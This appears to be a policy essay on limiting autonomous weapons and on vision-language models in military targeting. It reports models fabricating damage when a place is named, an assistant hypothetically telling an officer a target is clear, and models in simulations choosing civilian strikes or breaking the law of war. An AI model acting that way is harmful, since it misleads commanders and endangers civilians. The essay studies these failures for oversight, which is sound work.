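The table describes four types of weapon in general terms. Individual models differ.

| Weapon | What triggers it | Area | Duration | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
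| Ship defense gun | A missile or similar object approaching the ship | Close to the ship | While the crew leaves it in automatic mode | The crew |
| Vehicle protection system | An incoming rocket or anti-tank missile | Close to the vehicle | While the crew leaves it on | The crew |
| Sea mine | A ship that touches it or passes nearby | The minefield | Until it explodes, disarms itself or someone clears it | Usually nobody |
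| Radar-hunting munition | The signal of an enemy radar | A search area that the user sets | Until it strikes or runs out of fuel | An operator, if it has a working link |

A ship's gun can stay in automatic mode for hours with little risk to civilians, because hardly anything civilian flies toward a warship at the speed of a missile. The gun's narrow target profile and limited range make this long operating time acceptable. On a vehicle with a protection system, the crew can switch the system off when using it would be dangerous.

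No one supervises sea mines, so states limited them in other ways. The 1907 Hague Convention on contact mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the user lost control of them, and anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. States have therefore agreed before to a time limit that starts when human control of a weapon ends.

Radar-hunting munitions circle over an area until a radar transmits. Because the enemy chooses when and where to switch a radar on, the officer who launches the munition can't know whether the radar will be in an empty field or beside a clinic. The ICRC also uses these weapons to explain how to weigh a series of strikes. Normally the officer must compare the civilian harm from each strike with the advantage of that strike alone. But if the munitions are part of a coordinated attack on an air-defense system, the officer may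 consider what destroying each radar contributes to the whole attack.

### Drones in Ukraine that lose their link

Jamming and hills often cut the radio link between a Ukrainian pilot and a small attack drone shortly before impact. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) describes the solution, which is to add a small computer with a camera. The pilot hands over control for the last few hundred meters, and the computer steers the drone into the target. Basic versions follow a patch of contrast in the image, while newer ones can distinguish types of object.

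The technology has spread quickly. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that Ukrainian companies were developing standalone software for many kinds of drone. The newsletter Trench Art reports that short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, followed by longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites Ukraine's defense ministry as saying that onboard computers also replace manual guidance during long-range drones' final approach.

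Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, because the pilot has already chosen the target. At 100 kilometers an hour, it flies the last 300 meters alone in about 11 seconds, so the pilot's judgment is only seconds old when the drone hits. But if the link is gone and someone steps in front of the target, the pilot cannot call off the strike.

Other drones appear to search for targets themselves. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornet drones that autonomously hunt for Russian supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. The Strategist mentions only an autonomous lock in the final stage, which could mean that a person still chooses each truck. Whether a person makes that choice matters because civilians also drive trucks.

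Ukraine had already tried a wider search. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that ten quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in a single test about two years earlier. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language account, adds that the drones lost their link after entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked without human intervention.

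On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, where it picked its own target and hit a building. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that investigators judged the drone autonomous because it had cameras but no antenna to link it to an operator. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The San Juan Daily Star that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

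The operators had limited the search to a very small area, but they should have expected civilians there. Without a link, they also had no way to stop the attack.

### How many look-alikes the weapon will meet

In an invented example, a weapon searches 10 square kilometers for missile launchers. Civilian vehicles that look somewhat like launchers appear at a rate of 0.2 per square kilometer per hour, and 2 percent of them trigger a strike. The number of look-alikes the weapon should meet in two hours is:

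0.2 × 10 × 2 = 4

The chance that the weapon ignores all four look-alikes is 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 8 percent. In 24 hours the weapon should meet 48 look-alikes, which raises that chance to about 62 percent (1 − 0.98⁴⁸). To keep it below 1 percent, an officer would have to switch the weapon off after about 15 minutes.

The calculation assumes that look-alikes appear at a constant rate, but the rate can change suddenly in war. Suppose that after an hour, shelling drives people out of a nearby town and traffic in the area increases twentyfold. The weapon would then meet 2 look-alikes in the first hour and 40 in the second, and the chance of a wrongful strike over the two hours would be about 57 percent instead of 8 percent.

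It also assumes that the encounters are independent, so that a mistake about one vehicle does not make another mistake more likely. But civilians often travel in convoys, and software tends to repeat its errors. Suppose the four look-alikes are water tankers of the same model, and the weapon either ignores them all or mistakes them all for launchers. If the chance of mistaking that model is 2 percent, a wrongful strike is less likely than in the original example, but a weapon with enough munitions could destroy all four tankers. A weapon that makes this mistake could repeat it on every mission near a village that depends on those tankers.

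### How the officer's assessment ages

In the formula, searching 10 square kilometers for two hours carries the same risk as searching 40 for half an hour. In practice, the longer search is more dangerous in one respect, because the officer's information gets older. With a two-hour limit, the weapon may act on a judgment made two hours earlier, and the intelligence behind it may be older still.

Suppose an officer activates the weapon over a valley at 6 a.m., after confirming that the only vehicles there are enemy launchers. At 7, families fleeing a shelled town drive into the valley. At 8, the crew of one launcher hangs out a white sheet and waits beside the vehicle to surrender. At 9, a ceasefire takes effect. If the weapon is still active, it may strike a family's truck, kill soldiers who are surrendering or break the ceasefire.

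More accurate software could prevent the strike on the family's truck, but not necessarily the other two, because their targets are real launchers. To prevent those strikes, someone would have to recall the weapon, or its time limit would have to expire before 8.

The ICRC says a commander's instructions before an attack are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after the attack begins. A commander can't avoid this duty by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall. If another available weapon would let someone intervene and reduce harm to civilians, the commander may have to use that one.

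### Open sea, desert and city

SIPRI recommends considering how predictable, observable and controllable an environment is, and whether the enemy can interfere. The table again uses 10 square kilometers and a 2 percent error rate, with invented rates of look-alikes for four places.

| Place | Look-alikes per square kilometer per hour | Time until the chance of a wrongful strike reaches 1% | What the officer can do to keep civilians away |
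|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.001 | 50 hours | Declare an exclusion zone and watch it by radar |
| Desert | 0.01 | 5 hours | Watch the roads, though a warning may not reach travelers |
| Valley with a village | 0.2 | 15 minutes | Warn the villagers and block the road |
| City | 20 | 9 seconds | Very little |

The sea is the easiest case, but naval weapons often search much larger areas. In an area of 1,000 square kilometers, the 50 hours would shrink to half an hour. A crew can also misjudge what enters its area, as the Vincennes crew did with an airliner.

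A desert has fewer people, but those who cross it may travel at night, away from roads, in the same pickup trucks that fighters use. An officer who has watched the area for a week may still know very little about them.

In a city, almost any search long enough to be useful would be too long, because soldiers and civilians are close together and a strike that damages a power or water line can harm people far from the target. The ICRC has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to places without civilians, which would rule out nearly every city. Even after an evacuation, somebody would have to establish that nobody was left indoors.

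### The military case for wider limits

An army has good reasons to want more than 15 minutes. If a drone must stop whenever it loses its link, the enemy can easily stop it by jamming. The Strategist reports that drones able to strike more than 100 kilometers away have severely disrupted Russian supply lines, partly because their autonomous guidance makes them harder to jam. An enemy can also exploit a short time limit, since a launcher crew that knows the weapon will shut down after 15 minutes can stay hidden for 20.

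The San Juan Daily Star reports that supporters of self-targeting drones also argue that the drones can be more precise than human pilots. If that is true, a strict limit could lead an army to use pilots who make more mistakes. The encounter calculation partly supports this argument. If better software reduced the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the chance of a wrongful strike in 24 hours would fall from 62 percent to about 9 percent, close to the original risk for two hours. An army could reasonably allow longer searches as the software improves, provided it has tested the software on vehicles from the area.

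Better recognition doesn't keep the officer's assessment up to date, so an army that wants to let such a weapon search for a whole day needs a reliable way to recall it. Jamming, the main reason for giving the weapon more freedom, also makes recall less reliable. One compromise would let the drone keep flying after it loses its link but strike only targets a person had already chosen.

### Whether limits can replace judgment

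Limits reduce the number of situations that the officer did not foresee. In the valley example, cutting the search from 24 hours to 2 reduces the expected number of look-alikes from 48 to 4. But if one of those four is a water tanker that the weapon mistakes for a launcher, the limits do not protect it. The tanker is inside the area, the time has not run out, and there is no human observer who might notice the people carrying buckets.

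Setting the limits also requires judgment. Someone must decide whether destroying a launcher justifies an 8 percent chance of a wrongful strike. Someone must also choose the area, and the attack in Zaporizhzhia shows that keeping the area small helps little if it is badly chosen. SIPRI says that controls on the environment "do not discharge" users from their duty to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions.

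As the limits get tighter, the officer's judgment becomes more specific. A judgment about every launcher in a province over the next day must be general, while one about a single road over the next ten minutes can consider what is on that road. A pilot who locks on to a truck 11 seconds before impact is judging that particular truck. Tight limits are valuable because they keep the decision closely tied to a particular target that a person has assessed. The limits are tightest in the ordinary division of labor, where a person judges each target.

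### Paragraph 7B

In paragraph 7B of its text of December 18, 2025, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) asks states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by "limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale covers the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.

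The paragraph contains no figures, so a state could search a whole province for a day and still claim to have limited the duration and area. But one time limit for all weapons would make little sense, because 50 hours may be acceptable at sea and 15 minutes too long near a village. The number of engagements is easier to cap. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target object, and meet other conditions. A similar cap on autonomous weapons would limit the damage from a repeated error wherever the weapon was used.

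Paragraph 7D calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A weapon that nobody could recall would therefore comply if it had a timer, even if the timer ran for hours after a ceasefire.

Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* welcomed limits on duration, area and scale but objected that the draft did not require users to understand the weapon and its likely effects in the context of use. The December 2025 draft partly addresses this by calling for tests and training so that people understand the weapon's effects in different circumstances. But to judge whether a two-hour limit is strict or reckless, an officer also needs to know how often tankers in this valley would trigger a strike.

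The text also describes the scale of a single operation, not of a whole campaign. An army that flew the two-hour mission 100 times should expect about eight wrongful strikes, even if it respected the limits on every flight.

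## When one model both sees and interprets

An autonomous weapon that searches a valley for launchers performs one recognition task, which its developers fixed in advance. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer, so an analyst can ask "Is this a truck?" or "Is this building in civilian use?" with equal ease. The image can largely settle whether something is a truck, but whether a building is in civilian use is close to the legal question that most proposals reserve for people.

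### From fixed labels to open questions

A conventional classifier can only assign labels its developers gave it, so it can't identify a playground beside a truck unless they trained it to recognize playgrounds.

A vision-language model cuts the image into small patches and converts both the patches and the words of the question into numbers of the same kind. It processes these together and writes an answer a word or part of a word at a time. Developers train such models on images and enormous amounts of text, so the answer draws on what the model has learned about the world as well as what the picture shows. *DroneGround* (2026), a project on recognizing what drones carry, describes this as interpreting visual concepts "through language rather than fixed class labels".

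The table shows what a model would need in order to answer various questions about the truck beside the barn.

| Question | What the image shows | What the model has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a truck? | Its outline and wheels | Very little |
| What kind of truck is it? | A long cylinder on the back | Knowledge of launchers and tankers |
| What are the people doing? | Five people, two carrying containers | A purpose that would explain it |
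| Is the barn in civilian use? | Doors, tracks and hay | Assumptions about how farmers and armies use barns |
| Is the truck a threat? | Almost nothing relevant | Whose truck it is, what they intend, and what counts as a threat |

All five answers come from the same software in the same confident tone. The wording of a question can also settle part of the answer. "What weapon is the truck carrying?" presupposes a weapon. If the analyst adds that an informant reported a launcher in the district, the answer will probably draw on both the report and the picture, and the analyst will not know how much each contributed.

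### What a place name does to a picture

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, measured how much context can change an answer. They showed 27 models overhead images of 43 disaster sites, taken before and after the disaster, and asked whether each image showed damaged buildings. For each image, they kept the question the same and changed only the sentence before it, which named a place without mentioning any disaster.

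| Sentence before the question | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Names the place in the image | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| Names a place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| Names the place in the image and the date of its disaster | 21.6% | Not given |

One model correctly reported no damage in a picture of the port of Beirut taken before the 2020 explosion, but it reported damage when the request named the port. The models reported damage in 9.2 percent of plain gray images when the request gave a place and date, compared with 0.8 percent when it didn't.

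Sharper images would not solve this. Chen and colleagues examined ten models whose inner workings are public and found that the place name left the visual information intact but affected the answer later, while the models were processing the question. When they blocked the name and date from influencing that stage in nine of the models, the false alarm rate fell from 32.8 to 11.3 percent.

Giving the models an earlier image for comparison made the problem worse. The place name raised false alarms on intact areas by 5.6 percentage points with a single image and by 16.9 points with a before-and-after pair. Reviewers often compare old and new images to check a target record, as they could have done for the school in Minab. An army that gives this job to a vision-language model therefore needs to test it for the same effect.

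Leaving the name out helps only partly, because a model can still guess where a picture was taken. Chen and colleagues also used images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries. When the published models mistook a scene from a peaceful country for one in a country at war, they reported damage 19.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.9 percent when they mistook it for one in another peaceful country. The models' most common wrong guess was Ukraine, including for some images from Canada.

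These experiments dealt with disaster damage, and the effect may be smaller or larger for military targets. But a targeting request normally contains a place and a date, and often something more suggestive, such as "suspected naval facility".

Good analysts use context too, and a long vehicle in a district where launchers operate really is more likely to be a launcher. But the officer usually knows the context already and may count it twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of the truck being a launcher are 1 to 10. An informant's report multiplies the odds by 5, and the picture alone would multiply them by 4. Together they give odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If the model has read the report, its answer reflects both and multiplies the odds by 20. An officer who takes that answer as a reading of the picture alone, and then adds the informant's report, arrives at odds of 10 to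 1, or 91 percent.

### Counting, building use and look-alikes

Vision-language models also make ordinary mistakes, such as miscounting. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with SIREN, a system the researchers had built for such tasks, at counting buildings and blocked roads after 15 disasters. For destroyed homes, Claude's count was off by an average of 0.49 buildings per pair of images and SIREN's by 0.37. SIREN had some advantage because it had been trained on similar images and the two general models had not.

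The difference in speed was much larger. Answering eight questions about 100 square kilometers would take SIREN about 1.6 minutes, Claude about an hour and a half and GPT-6.1 Sol about four hours. An army that wants to search a province will therefore probably keep using narrow detectors for the first pass and save the general model for images that somebody has already singled out as suspicious.

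Gupta and colleagues point out that residential use "must be inferred from a building's appearance and surroundings". Use as a school must be inferred in the same way. Tehrani (2026) found in *DisasterInsight* that existing tests on satellite images mostly cover broad descriptions of a scene and do little to measure whether a model can work out what an individual building is for.

With special training, models can recognize military equipment well. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports 98 percent accuracy in identifying details of military vehicles in a public set of radar images. But accuracy on one set of images is a weak guide to performance in new terrain, and the vehicles that matter most are civilian ones that look military. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three models in a simulated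 defense against hostile drones that were mixed in with birds and similar-looking civilian drones. The models attacked at most one bird in 240 games, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more.

### Tests of legal judgment

Members of a University of Amsterdam project on AI legal assistants expect commanders to use chatbots to assess the legality of planned operations, so the model that interprets a picture might also advise on the law. Researchers have tested language models' legal judgment in several ways, and the results depend heavily on what the models are asked to do.

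Models do best on tests that ask what the rule is. In *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), models answered 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules on the law of war, the use of force and ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 percent. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can get this right without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

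Applying the rules is harder. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a plan of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. In situations that tested compliance with the law, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 percent of the time and the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, 31 percent. When the researchers compressed the smallest model to run on limited hardware, as an army might for use near the front, its compliance fell to 7.5 percent. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent.

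Li and colleagues found that models broke the law mainly because they failed to recognize that a legal limit applied. Misreading an image could have the same result, since a model that doesn't recognize a school is unlikely to apply the rules on schools. The scores deserve some caution because the three language models that did the grading, using checklists written by military lawyers, were also among the nine tested.

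In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three older models chose actions from a menu. The menu plainly named civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp, so strikes on them were not due to misidentification. The share of simulations with at least one civilian strike ranged from 16.7 percent for one model to 66.7 percent for another. Newer models may do better, but these differences suggest that the choice of model affects how readily a system will recommend harming civilians.

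Models usually refuse openly unlawful requests. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested eight models with such requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the 322 requests. Such refusals give little protection against mistakes, because an officer who believes a school is a naval facility will not ask for help attacking a school.

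All four tests supplied the facts in writing, so none shows how well a model would extract the facts from a blurred picture and then apply the law to them.

### Language models inside Maven

Armed forces already use language models without waiting for such tests. Shoker and Dorsey write that language models helped identify and prioritize targets in Iran. In a statement on February 26, two days before the war began, Anthropic's chief executive said that its Claude models were "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon for intelligence analysis and other work (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Public statements do not establish whether the models inside Maven interpret images themselves or work only with text and with detections from other software.

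The statement was part of a dispute over what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Amodei said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use (Fortune, 2026). DW summarizes the argument about weapons as being that AI is not yet reliable enough to run deadly weapons without a person in ultimate control. The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026) adds that Amodei did not rule out fully autonomous weapons for the future.

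On March 4 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic said it would sue (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). In September, in a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

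By then Maven no longer depended on Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He regretted that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, and said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had made no operational difference (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

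Preference and speed are poor measures of whether a model interprets a scene correctly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a place name raised false alarms by 12.1 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 22.5 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so switching models can change which buildings look damaged. An army that switches models should repeat its tests, even if the analysts' screens look the same.

The dispute also largely left out decision support. Anthropic objected to weapons that act without people. That objection would not cover an officer who asks a model whether a building is in civilian use and then orders the strike. Shoker and Dorsey argue that companies' red lines set "a remarkably low bar" for this reason, and they want attention to shift to the software that already helps people choose targets.

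### The case against commercial models in targeting

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, has argued more broadly against using commercial foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) for military targeting. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Khlaaf and colleagues, warned that these models were covertly spreading into intelligence, surveillance and targeting. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that armed forces are using undertested models to recommend targets despite known failures. They cite Israel's use of foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, although such models were much less accurate in Arabic than in English. A mistranslated phrase could feed into a system such as Lavender, where nobody would see that the evidence began as a translation.

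Current models handle a great deal of unfamiliar material, so Khlaaf and Myers West go too far when they also argue that such models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Accuracy in Arabic has probably improved as well. The complaint about testing has held up better. Shoker and Dorsey found in August 2026 that the tests companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell still leave out humanitarian law and military decision support. They would test the model together with its data, screen, staff and time pressure.

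### A second pair of eyes or a persuasive story

Vision-language models can answer open questions, which could make them a valuable check on people. A launcher detector flying over a village reports only launchers. A vision-language model could search the same image for any sign of civilians. It might report the sports field painted on the asphalt or the colored walls that were missing from the target database in the Minab case, even if no developer had listed "painted sports field" as a category.

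Such models can also help to check other software. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) used one to group a classifier's mistakes and describe what each group had in common. The model found problems the researchers had deliberately added to ordinary images. With military images, it grouped the mistakes by the surroundings shown in them, but its descriptions of different groups overlapped, so an engineer would have learned less from them.

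The Pentagon says its civilian-protection center built a layer of information about civilians for Maven. It says the center also built an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this, and that validating information faster does not mean validating it correctly.

The same fluency can also mislead. Suppose the model describes the scene by the barn as "personnel loading equipment onto a launcher concealed beside a farm building", when the picture shows people carrying containers to a long vehicle next to a barn. "Personnel", "equipment", "launcher" and "concealed" are all interpretations, but they read like observations, and an officer with 86 seconds is unlikely to separate them from what the picture shows. Confidence scores would not help much. When a place name and date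 led models to report damage that was not there, their median stated confidence was 85 out of 100, compared with 90 for correct reports.

A model may also tell people what they want to hear. The Hague's *AI in the battlefield* reports a hypothetical example from Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, in which an assistant tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in. Developers know this tendency well from ordinary chatbots.

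An army could get much of the benefit with less of the danger by letting the model flag reasons not to strike but never approve a target. If the model reports a playground that isn't there, someone spends a few minutes checking. Until tests have shown how often the model misses playgrounds, the staff shouldn't take the lack of a report as evidence that there isn't one. But a staff under pressure to find targets may soon start to treat the lack of a warning as approval.

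### What can still be kept apart

One way to preserve the division of labor is to make the model list what it sees before it interprets anything. Chen and colleagues tried this by having models describe visible damage before answering. Without that step, naming the place and date in the request raised false alarms by 14.5 points. Describing the damage first shrank this increase by only 5 points, partly because false alarms rose when the request named no place.

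Telling the models to rely only on the image worked better, cutting the effect to 3.3 points, but it also lowered their detection of real damage by 21.3 points. They had mostly become more reluctant to answer yes. In targeting, that reluctance would spare some civilian trucks if the question were "Is this a launcher?" but would put people in danger if it were "Are there civilians here?"

SIREN separates the steps more firmly. Trained classifiers label each building and road, and then a short program selects and counts them, so a reviewer can see which buildings the answer is based on. This works well for counting and measuring distances. But labeling a building as residential is still an interpretation by the classifier that may be wrong, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong label can cause errors in several answers.

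Another approach is to check the model's answer against other software. Other models of the same kind are a poor choice. A majority vote of all 27 models still left an effect of 12.3 points, presumably because they had learned about the same disasters from much the same text. Including a specialized damage detector's estimate in the request did more, cutting the effect from 14.5 points to 8.2. But an effect of 6.6 points remained even when the researchers supplied the true share of damaged buildings. It would therefore make sense to show the detector's result directly to the reviewer instead of passing it through the language model. Chen and colleagues did not test that arrangement, or radar images, which would provide more independent evidence than a second analysis of the same photograph.

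The most promising safeguard for targeting may be to ask the model every question twice, with and without the added place and date, and send a person any case in which the answer changes. By design, this removed the effect of the added information, but it left 16.5 percent of cases unanswered. That is a serious drawback for rescuers in a hurry, but an army that sets its own pace can have analysts review those cases. At the same rate, 1,000 targets would produce 165 cases to review, or about 82 hours of work at half an hour each. The method would still miss any mistake the model makes both times, including those that come from its own guess about the location.

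An armed force could also reserve certain questions for people, such as whether a building is in civilian use, whether a person is a fighter and whether the expected harm is excessive. Software could block requests for these conclusions. However, a model that is not allowed to call a man a fighter can still describe him as "moving tactically", and the person who answers the reserved question may have little else to go on. To measure the effect of such descriptions, the force could give one group of analysts only the pictures and another group the pictures with the model's descriptions, then compare their answers with what was there. If the second group repeats the model's mistakes, people are no longer answering the reserved questions independently.
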